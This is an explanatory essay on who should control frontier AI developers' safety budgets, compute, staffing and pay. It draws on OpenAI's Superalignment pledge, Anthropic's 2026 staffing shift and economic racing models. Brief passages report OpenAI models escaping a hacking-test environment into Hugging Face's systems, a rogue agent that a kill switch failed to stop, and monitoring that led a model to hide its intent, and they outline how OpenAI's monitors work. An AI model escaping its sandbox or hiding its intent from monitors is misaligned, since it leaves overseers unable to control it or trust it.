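# Who should control AI developers' safety-team budgets, staffing and compensation

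## The decisions in dispute and the people who could make them

Frontier AI developers, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Each of these three companies employs safety teams, people whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of the company's own AI systems. Some teams test whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Others study why models deceive people, or build software that monitors models in use and intervenes when they misbehave.

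AI developers pay for their own safety work, and management, meaning the chief executive and the executives who report to them, largely decides how much to do. Critics object that a safety team's findings can delay a product that the same executives want to sell. They would move some of these decisions to the board, the directors who hold legal authority over the company and appoint its chief executive. Alternatively, they would use an independent body, meaning a decision-maker outside the company that neither management nor the board can appoint, pay or remove at will. If the company had to carry out that body's decision on safety resources or pay, the decision would be a binding external determination. The argument for leaving these decisions with management is that executives know the work and have to keep the company solvent.

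### Six decisions

"Who should control safety?" sounds like one question. It covers at least six:

1. the total safety budget, meaning how much money safety work gets in a year;
2. the share of compute, the computing power that a developer uses to train, run and study its models;
3. headcount, or how many people the team may employ;
4. who leads the team, and who can remove that person;
5. reassignment, or who may move staff into and out of safety work;
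6. pay, which includes salary, bonus and equity (shares, or rights to shares, whose value rises and falls with the company's).

One of these decisions can undo the effect of another. For example, a team with plenty of money and few chips cannot run many experiments. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that the company had been short of compute for years and that every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they get. "The most intense internal conversations we have are about that allocation," he said.

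Even an order to raise safety's share of compute would leave management to choose where the extra compute comes from, unless the order covered that too. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research (the work that makes models more powerful). If the developer takes the extra compute from customers, more powerful models arrive on the same dates as before. If it takes the compute from capability research, they arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time but also makes customers wait for better models.

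Reassignment can change a team faster than hiring. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that dozens had already moved, mostly from the teams that train models and run them for users. A chief executive who can make such transfers can presumably reverse them, and a headcount target set the previous year would not prevent that unless it also restricted transfers.

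### How a company makes and changes its budget

A budget is a plan in numbers. It most commonly covers one year, according to the textbook publisher OpenStax. O'Reilly's *Budgets, Operating Plans, and Forecasts* describes a traditional cycle in which staff prepare detailed estimates from July to October, revise them into November and take the result to the board in December. Over the following year, the company compares its actual spending with the plan.

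Management makes most budget decisions before December. CAUL OER Collective's *The Budgeting Process*, another textbook, describes how top management collects what employees know about customers and costs, predicts revenue, chooses projects and allocates funds to each department accordingly. The board then sees a finished budget, which it can approve without discussing the safety team, since the team may have only a single line in the document or none.

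Large corporations often set the annual budget inside a plan of three to seven years, and McKinsey's *Keep calm and allocate capital* describes the usual process as too rigid to shift resources mid-year. OpenAI's compute allocations, by contrast, seem to have been too easy to change. Fortune (2024) reported that the company reassessed its regular compute budget every quarter, and it could also reallocate compute faster than that. When an image generator went viral in March 2025, OpenAI took "a bunch of compute from research" to serve the new users, Brockman recalled in remarks quoted by Gizmodo. He described this as "sacrificing the future for the present". He was referring to research in general and did not say how much of the compute came from safety work.

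Approving a safety team's budget in December may therefore do little to guarantee what the team has in April. The usual protection is a ring-fenced budget, which is money or compute that nobody may move to another purpose during the budget period. The drawback is waste when the protected team cannot use everything it has.

### From proposing a number to setting it

A person or body can hold quite different powers over each of the six decisions.

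- *Propose*: put forward the figure to which everyone else reacts.
- *Be consulted*: comment before the decision, with no right to change it.
- *Approve*: the plan takes effect only after a yes.
- *Veto*: the plan takes effect unless there is a no.
- *Set a floor*: fix a minimum amount or share and leave the rest to others.
- *Set the amount*: fix the figure itself.

If the board does nothing, a plan goes ahead when the board holds only a veto but stalls when it needs the board's approval. Neither power lets the board increase a safety budget itself. It can reject a budget that is too small, but management drafts the replacement. A spending floor does raise a budget that is too low, though management may then treat the minimum as the target. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed floors for compute, and Gan notes that its plan would guarantee minimum shares to customers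 as well as to safety research.

Control over a single decision can also be split among several parties. Suppose an outside body requires a company to give safety work at least 8 percent of its compute, and a board committee must approve the share that management proposes. If management proposes 5 percent, it has to raise the figure to at least 8, and the committee can still refuse to approve anything below 10. The outside body has no say over who leads the safety team or what its members earn.

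Splitting authority can look stronger on paper than it is. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, examined how OpenAI then handled signs of dangerous capabilities in its models. A testing team reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which could recommend precautions. The company's leaders decided what to do, and the board could veto their decision or order something else. But the board relied on the advisory group's information to know when a veto was needed, and the chief executive appointed that group after only consulting the board. The procedure covered risky models rather than budgets, but a similar split over budgets would have the same weakness. Caputo's remedies are board ratification of appointments, protection from removal, and separate funding that does not depend on the company's growth.

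### The candidates

*Management* makes these decisions now. The board appoints the chief executive and sets their pay. The chief executive chooses the other executives and, through them, nearly everyone else, including the head of safety.

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the *board* and the company pays the directors. A board may delegate a subject to a committee of its members. Directors work part-time and depend on others for facts, so many companies have control functions, which are units that check the parts of the business that earn revenue. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) recommends that AI developers have one kind of control function, an internal team that examines the company's risk management and reports directly to the board, independently of senior management. He concedes that senior management can capture such a team.

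A *controlling trust or foundation* sits above the board and picks some or all of its members. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, can elect a majority of the directors but has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, and by Anthropic's account the trustees have no financial stake in the company. The founding documents determine who pays the people who run a trust or foundation. A foundation generally pays them out of its own assets, and if those assets are mostly shares in the developer, the foundation has a reason to want the developer to grow.

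An *independent body* needs someone other than the company to appoint and pay it: a legislature, a court, or perhaps an industry fund with mandatory contributions. Outside evaluators don't necessarily meet this standard. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will assess its models and safeguards from inside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes access to unreleased models, source code and staff discussions. OpenAI selected these evaluators, and although they may turn out to be blunt critics, their task is to assess and report, and they have no authority over the company's spending.

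A *regulator* is a government agency with legal power over a whole industry. Politicians usually appoint its leaders, and taxes or industry levies usually fund it. It meets the definition of an independent body if the companies have no power over it, but politicians may still be able to influence it. Some agencies are protected from political influence too. Caputo gives the example of the US Federal Reserve, which is funded by interest from government securities and whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms.

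For AI developers in the United States, this candidate is mostly hypothetical. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary and runs to 308 words. AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* reports that it asks them to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. Amodei wants a law that would let regulators block the training or release of a model whose risks they find unacceptable. This veto might well lead a company to spend more on safety to avoid having its models blocked, but it would not give the regulator control over the company's safety budget.

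### What a public benefit corporation is

Anthropic's legal form affects what its board may do. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives the company's full name as Anthropic, PBC. PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose stated in its founding certificate. Directors of an ordinary company in Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, ultimately work for shareholder value.

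This balancing duty permits directors to spend on safety more than it requires them to. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors satisfy it if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so people whom the company endangers cannot. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the company or, if its shares trade on a national exchange, at least $2 million worth if that is less. Since $2 million is a tiny stake in a giant listed company, a qualifying shareholder would be easy to find, but the suit would be hard to win.

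Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on these duties on July 29, 2026, in a dispute over a financing that would raise two investors' stake in a company from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the court dismissed the claims under that lenient test and read its last clause as ruling out only corporate waste. Safety spending did not come up, but under the same test a board that had studied the matter and had no conflict of interest could probably defend either a generous safety budget or a thin one.

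### Is a refusal engineer's salary safety spending?

All of these powers depend on what counts as safety work, and the boundary is unclear. For example, an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help growing a pathogen, makes the model safer. Her work also makes the model sell better, because a bank does not want a chatbot that might bring it bad publicity.

Her salary counts under the definition of a safety team because her main job is to reduce the dangers of the company's own systems. The definition applies whether or not anyone profits from the work. It would be absurd to count only unprofitable work, since the safety team would then shrink every time customers learned to care about safety.

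Suppose she instead works on a product team, where she spends three days in ten on refusals and the rest on making the model better at spreadsheets. She is not on the safety team, because safety is no longer her main job. But safety resources include the money, compute and staff that a company gives to safety work anywhere in the company, so three-tenths of her salary counts as a safety resource. Two accountants working honestly from the same payroll could therefore describe the company differently if one counted safety-team members and the other counted hours of safety work.

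That matters little until the number has consequences. Suppose an outside body orders a developer to spend at least 10 percent of its research budget on safety. The developer already spends 4 percent on safety work that brings in no revenue, and another 6 percent on refusal training that it would have paid for anyway to help sales. It can comply immediately by labelling the refusal training as safety, which makes nobody safer. Gan finds a related problem in his simulations. In his model, promising safety research a constant share of compute before anyone knows which methods will work has little downside unless the safety work also advances capability. The share set aside for safety then also produces a more powerful model, much as refusal training also produces a more saleable one.

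Compute raises the same difficulty. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent in compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Watching a model for misbehaviour surely reduces danger, but if a developer added that much monitoring to everything it ran, a sixth of its compute would become safety compute even if it ran no additional experiments. Similarly, the people at Anthropic who protect model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, keep a dangerous system away from criminals but also keep valuable property away from competitors.

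It is probably most useful to count the refusal engineer's salary as safety spending but record it on a separate line, for work that reduces danger and that the company would pay for anyway. Deciding which line an expense belongs on requires knowing what management would have bought if safety brought in no customers. Outsiders cannot observe that, and managers have a strong incentive to give a flattering answer. Deciding what counts as safety work is therefore a power in itself, and an outside body that sets a minimum for safety spending may have much less control than it appears to if management still defines the term.

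## Management control: what developers promised, spent and staffed

Managers have a reasonable claim to control safety spending, partly because they already know much of what the decisions require. Suppose two researchers at a frontier developer each ask for a thousand chips for three months. One wants to search inside a model for signs that it is deceiving people, and the other wants to train a second model to monitor the first. Whoever chooses between them has to know how earlier experiments went, when the next model will finish training, and whether either method is likely to work on it. A research executive already knows most of this. An outside body would have to get the information from that executive and then hire people of similar skill to check it.

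The right research to fund also changes from month to month. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the post that announced its best-known safety team, OpenAI said it expected its research priorities to "evolve substantially". Executives who control the budget can follow up a promising result the same week. An outside body that made annual awards would have to commit the money before anyone knew which methods worked.

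Speed matters even more in an emergency. If a model breaks out of its test environment on a Saturday, executives can stop the test and have the engineers who built the environment working on the problem by Sunday, because those engineers already work for them and know the system. An outside body could order the company to spend more, but the extra money could not produce that knowledge over a weekend.

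People outside the safety team make many of the choices that determine how dangerous a model is. They pick its training data, design the tasks it is rewarded for completing, and decide what it may do on a customer's computer. An executive with authority over all of them can also make safety part of every job. A big, well-protected safety team might even make things worse if everyone else concluded that safety was no longer their responsibility.

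Finally, executives get the blame both if a careless company causes a disaster and if an over-careful one loses customers to a rival that takes more risks. A body that set only the safety budget would hear about the disasters but not the lost customers, so it would probably ask for too much safety spending. This argument works only if a disaster would hurt the executives enough to hold their attention, which is doubtful when most of the victims would be strangers.

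The most detailed evidence of how managers have used their control over safety teams comes from a promise OpenAI made in July 2023.

### Twenty percent of what?

OpenAI's new Superalignment team had four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people, which means making them do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human at alignment research and then scale up its work with "vast amounts of compute", so the plan depended on having a lot of chips.

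OpenAI promised that, over four years, it would put 20 percent of the compute it had already secured into aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike's comment on Twitter that this was "not a small amount".

OpenAI's July 2023 compute pledge was smaller than it sounded. It covered 20 percent of the compute "secured to date," so any compute OpenAI acquired afterwards did not count. The phrase "over the next four years" set a deadline of July 2027 but no schedule. Some press coverage missed both points. A South China Morning Post headline described the project as using a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. Almost three years later, a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint still described the pledge as a promise to use 20 percent of the company's computing power on safety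 research.

To see how much this matters, suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute when it made the pledge, then used 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units over the next four years, or 4,000 in all.

| What the pledge might mean | Units over four years | Share of the 4,000 units used |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units in total | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 units every year | 80 | 2% |
| 20% of all compute used each year | 800 | 20% |

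The wording fits the first row best, but the newspapers described something like the last row, which is forty times as large. Even under the first row, it is unclear when the 20 units are due. Five units a year would be 5 percent of the company's compute in the first year and less than 0.2 percent in the fourth. OpenAI could also keep its promise by providing one unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the fourth.

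The team itself didn't know which version was right. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation, quotes a person familiar with the team's work who said there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent a year, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years with the bulk in the fourth. A team leader planning a large experiment for the following spring could not have said how much of the promised computing power would be available for it.

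### What the team got

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Between the quarterly meetings on compute allocation, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for new projects, but executives routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions.

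In December 2023 the team published a paper on experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. But according to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

A 2026 New Yorker investigation found that the team received 1 to 2 percent of compute, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. This second-hand account doesn't make clear what the percentage is a share of. If it means the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, then in the example above the team got one or two of its 20 units during the ten months it existed, compared with about four under an even schedule. One would also expect this figure if OpenAI had chosen the schedule that left most of the compute to the fourth year.

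The technical case for that schedule does not explain the refusals. The team was supposed to build an automated researcher first and run it on a huge scale afterwards, so it would have needed most of its compute late. But it was asking for more compute than it had, and the people who ran it presumably knew what stage their plan had reached.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortages started. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, then lost his board seat and stopped directing the team. The sources said that nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

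Both accounts reflect badly on management. If the five are right, the allocation depended partly on personal disputes, which have nothing to do with technical knowledge. If the sixth is right, OpenAI was failing to supply the team from about the time it was advertising for researchers to join.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to the request for comment. But Leike backed their account of the shortage under his own name, writing when he resigned, "Sometimes we were struggling for compute." The refusals are therefore fairly well established, though the exact share is much less so.

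### The end of Superalignment

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, ten months into the planned four-year project. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and would reassign them within the company.

Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and described a different approach, which Kahn summarises as much more testing of the models the company was developing and less theoretical work on making future ones safe.

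This could have been a sound research decision. An executive who comes to believe that tests on real models teach more than theories about hypothetical ones ought to move the compute, even if that contradicts a blog post from the year before. But it could equally have been an excuse to use the compute for products. The refused requests don't show which it was, and Altman and Brockman stated their preference only after the team's leaders had left. Managers' expertise is the main argument for leaving the choice to them, but it also makes the choice hard for anyone else to check.

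The departures continued. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said that about 30 people there had once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. By August 2024 about 16 were left. Nobody had organised the departures. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he told Goldman (2024) for the Fortune article *Exodus at OpenAI*.

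Kokotajlo had quit in April and was a critic of the company, so his count is an informed estimate. He also said that some of those who stayed after the team broke up were doing similar work in other teams, which suggests that some of the research survived. Goldman notes that several prominent AI researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, think the danger from AGI is overhyped. If they are right, a company that lets such a group shrink is managing its money well. But OpenAI could hardly use that defence, because it had told the public that superintelligence might lead to human extinction.

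Altman later gave his own explanation for the loss of safety staff at OpenAI. He told the New Yorker that his "vibes" were a poor match for much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. Researchers who disagree with a chief executive's approach to safety can leave, and some earlier ones left and founded Anthropic. Management's power to move staff within days doesn't help much if the staff then resign. In the same interview, Altman defended his changing commitments by saying that things in his field "change extremely quickly". That is a good argument for leaving managers free to change course, but it would also excuse any broken promise.

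### Did OpenAI break its word?

In the summer of 2024, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. The company replied in a letter that it was doing so, and that it had meant the compute for safety work throughout the company from the start, not just for one team.

The 2023 announcement partly supports this. In it, OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but said many teams would contribute, with work ranging from new methods to deployment. OpenAI did not promise the team the full 20 percent. But the first paragraph introduced the team and the compute in one sentence, as parts of one effort, so the people who joined had good reason to think most of the compute was for them.

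The letter also broadened the commitment's purpose. In 2023 the compute was for aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. In 2024 the compute was for "AI safety", which also covers refusal training, so OpenAI could meet the whole commitment without running any additional experiments on superintelligence.

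Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the literal promise, which it has until July 2027 to keep. OpenAI's assurance to the senators gave no figure for the compute used so far, so a reader in 2024 could not test it. I think the promise failed because it was too loose. OpenAI could refuse the team's requests, lose its leaders and disband it within a year without clearly violating anything. A useful pledge would have stated its base, set a yearly schedule, defined the work, and given somebody the right to demand the chips.

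### Counting the safety staff

The columnist whose piece appeared in Mint in March 2026 asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI for figures on their staff, and all four declined. She then turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. It identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy, about one in thirty of the four companies' estimated total of more than 11,000 employees.

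The method can overcount or undercount safety staff. Glass.ai considered people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for finding flaws. But it could find only people whose work had left some public trace. An engineer who monitors models full-time but has not updated her LinkedIn page since graduating would not appear.

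OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said that the estimates were too low, but again declined to give their own. xAI did not reply. Anthropic objected in the most detail, saying that Glass.ai's count of 119 safety staff there "materially understates" how many people work on reducing the risks of advanced AI as their day job. It added that it builds safety into all its key teams.

If the roughly 10,600 employees whom Glass.ai did not count spent an average of 5 percent of their time on safety, their work would equal that of about 530 full-time people, more than all the specialists in the count. A small error in estimating these employees' safety work could therefore matter more than a large error in counting the safety teams. However, the companies have payroll records and organisation charts, and they could have published one number for specialists and a rough estimate for everyone else.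 Safety work spread across a company is also very hard to identify in its accounts, and an executive could cut it without closing a team.

One in thirty doesn't prove neglect either, because what a safety team can achieve depends on its quality and compute as well as its size. According to the same column, a core team of about a dozen people, in a company of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding, which won its chief executive a Nobel Prize. The columnist offers this as an example of a small humanitarian project that attracted outsized publicity, but it also shows that a dozen people can solve a famous problem. The Superalignment team was short of compute rather than researchers.

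The count is most useful as a rough baseline for how large these teams were in early 2026, before the developers began moving people and computing power towards safety.

### The shift of 2026

Two events put pressure on OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills got out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code. On August 7, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" risk, the level at which a model can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems by itself.

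On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding good results. The company's largest planned training run was also on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI as saying, "we temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

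OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes. Some programs read the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it acts, and others examine the model's internal state. Both pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert the safety, security and research teams. The company aims to raise the alert within 30 minutes, and if staff cannot clear the warning in that time, the run stops. The system covers all use of Astra, and all training and testing in which models at or above a certain capability level can use software tools.

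This 20 percent is the extra compute that monitoring requires, as a share of the compute used to run models (not update them) on the work that OpenAI monitors. It is unrelated to the 20 percent figure from 2023. If monitored work used a tenth of the company's compute, monitoring would add 2 percent to the total. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its work it monitors, but said it would not pass the cost on to customers.

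This is a substantial sum, and management committed it within weeks of a serious failure. An outside body probably could not have designed the system as quickly or known which runs to cover. But David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI before he left in the autumn, argues that the company fixes problems only once they emerge, which practically guarantees failures. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises his essay, in which he cites the Hugging Face break-in and a later case where a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue AI agent. Monitoring may also catch today's models misbehaving, but it won't by itself show anyone how to align a system much smarter than its overseers, which was the aim of the research OpenAI promised in 2023. The year before it committed the money, OpenAI had found that this sort of monitoring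 can lead a model to hide its intent.

In August, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page report on the risks of its models and said that a pause was unnecessary as long as its existing safeguards held. But by November 30, Dario Amodei had announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would postpone the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that its purpose was to hold Anthropic to a higher standard.

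The same essay announced the transfer of more than 100 employees to safety and security. That is a large change compared with the 119 safety staff Glass.ai had found at Anthropic in March. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic considered the March figure much too low and because some of the people who moved are protecting the company's secrets from theft. Even so, a chief executive appears to have enlarged the company's safety effort by a large fraction with a single decision. A hiring campaign could not have done that, especially not with senior technical leaders who already knew the models.

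Besides changing its staffing, Anthropic built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, Mathur reports. It will also try a 14-day wait after it trains each model that advances the frontier. During the wait, nobody may use the model for research that makes future models more capable, but safety researchers may use it once the company has cleared it for internal use. This is an unusual way of favouring safety work, because it lets safety researchers use the new model in their research before colleagues who work on capabilities.

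Amodei wrote of "costly delays", a phrase quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and pointed out that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had gone public only eleven days earlier. Investors do not seem to have minded, since the shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, according to the Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the claim that a listed company could never afford such a decision.

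### How long a decision lasts

These episodes are evidence against the claim that management will never put safety ahead of a product. Executives at two companies did so in the same year, at some expense. They used the advantages claimed for management control, namely knowledge of the systems and authority over the people who build them.

The transfers give much less assurance that the staff will stay, because nothing prevents the same executives from moving everyone back. With the next training run postponed, Anthropic could probably spare people from its training teams more easily than usual. When the run begins, those teams will want them back, and Amodei will have to decide whether to return them, perhaps with a rival's release a few weeks away.

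Anthropic has already withdrawn a stronger commitment than a transfer. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on the safeguards its models require, used to commit it to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. The third version, adopted in February 2026, dropped that commitment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, gives a critic's list of the company's disappointing decisions, which includes this change. It also gives Amodei's list of costly decisions that count in the company's favor, such as delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Nine months after dropping its promise to slow down, Anthropic slowed down anyway, so its written policy would have been a poor guide to its conduct in either direction.

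Safety researchers cannot plan around good management, even if an optimist could take the evidence above as proof that it matters more than good rules. Researchers on a three- or four-year project need some confidence that they will still have compute in the third year, and the Superalignment team could not count on having it the next quarter, despite its employer's public promise. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought OpenAI's effort in August looked genuine, but said that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment turns out to be to verify. The Next Web article that reports his view also mentions a run of departures from OpenAI's safety teams, including several senior alignment staff.

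In his November essay, quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he goes on to ask for legislation. For now, however, Anthropic's delay relies on self-regulation. Amodei has said that he will extend it if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, and the company's own management will decide whether it is satisfied.

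## Why a developer might spend too little on safety

Anthropic's managers could be honest and well informed and still spend too little on safety. A developer pays the full cost of its safety work but would bear only part of the harm that the work prevents. The level of safety spending that is best for the company is therefore lower than the level that is best for everyone. Economists call the harm that falls on other people an externality. The standard example is a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours but which would have to pay for filters itself.

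### The gap in numbers

Imagine one developer and one possible disaster, which would do harm worth L. If the developer spends nothing on safety, the disaster happens with probability p0. If it spends s, the probability falls to

p0 · e^(−ks)

where e is about 2.718 and k measures how much the money achieves. Every extra dollar removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains, so the early dollars remove the most.

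Society does best when safety spending plus expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) is as small as possible. It should spend until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, which happens at

s = ln(k · p0 · L) / k

where ln is the natural logarithm. A company that bears only a share λ of the harm stops when the last dollar saves the company itself a dollar, at

s = ln(k · p0 · λ · L) / k

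In an invented example, a disaster would do $1 trillion of harm, the chance of one without safety work is 1 percent, k is 0.002 per $1 million, and the company bears 10 percent of the harm.

| | Safety spending | Remaining chance of disaster | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | $1,498 million | 0.05% | $500 million |
| Best for the company | $347 million | 0.5% | $5,000 million |

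By stopping early, the company saves $1,151 million. Expected harm rises by $4,500 million, of which $4,050 million falls on other people.

The gap between the two amounts is ln(1/λ)/k, which doesn't depend on the size of the harm or its original probability. Convincing the executives that a disaster is twice as likely as they thought would raise both their spending and the best amount for society by $347 million, leaving the gap unchanged. If the company bore 5 percent or less of the harm, it would spend nothing.

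None of this requires bad managers, since a board that served only the shareholders would make the same calculation. But λ can include conscience as well as lawsuits and lost sales, because an executive who cares about strangers will act as though the company's share were larger. It is hard for anyone outside the company to know how much larger.

### Racing

In this example, safety costs only money. When companies are competing, it also takes time, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how that can lead teams to reduce their precautions, even when they would lose everything in a disaster.

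In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project succeeds with 70 percent probability and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on the enmity between them, and ranges from 1 at enmity 0, where it doesn't mind who wins, to 0 at enmity 1, where losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

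Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that trims its safety slightly is a little more likely to win. It also runs a little more risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. Each team keeps trimming until the two effects balance, which happens at

safety = μ / (enmity × number of teams)

or at full safety if that figure is 1 or more. With μ at 1 and enmity at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but five still have a 60 percent chance of disaster.

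μ determines how much a team can gain by skipping precautions. When μ is high, skill decides most races, so a team gives up little by being careful. At a μ of 2, even two bitter rivals take full precautions.

In Armstrong's model, letting every team see how capable the others are can increase the risk of disaster, because the leader knows how close the runner-up is and takes only as much care as its lead allows. With two teams, μ at 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about transparency. It studies two firms that keep adjusting their speed in response to each other, and finds that slowing down is harder to sustain when each can hide its progress for a while, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. The later paper is probably the better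 guide on this point, because real developers release models every few months and watch each other closely, while Armstrong's teams choose only once.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that companies can restrain themselves without government intervention. In their model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, so both hold back out of self-interest when the risk is high enough, and both race when it is low. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. But a risk too low to make the companies hold back could still be far too high for everyone else.

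A developer might spend too little on safety because it is racing its rivals or because it ignores the harm it could do to others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate these causes by modeling three labs during the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The racing labs get through this period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule that served their joint interests. The contest for commercial leadership explains 65 percent of the resulting difference in catastrophe risk if full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and 44 percent if it has a 25 percent chance. The rest comes from each lab ignoring the danger it creates for the other labs.

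These figures describe a scenario in which Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race as fast as he had assumed. He counts only the labs' own losses, and including harm to the public would make the externality larger.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts it towards speed. If the market is big enough, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. There is also a little evidence from human participants. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took account of their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. A game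 differs greatly from a company with a safety team, but the result is what one would expect of a developer whose rival has just released a better model.

Developers have less reason to race if coming first brings little advantage, and some writers doubt that it brings much in AI. An essay in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy one another's advances, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would let an early leader keep its customers. If so, enmity in Armstrong's sense is lower than the companies believe, but they still act on what they believe. Competition can also make firms too slow to deploy. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may wait so that it can learn from its rivals' experiments at no cost to itself.

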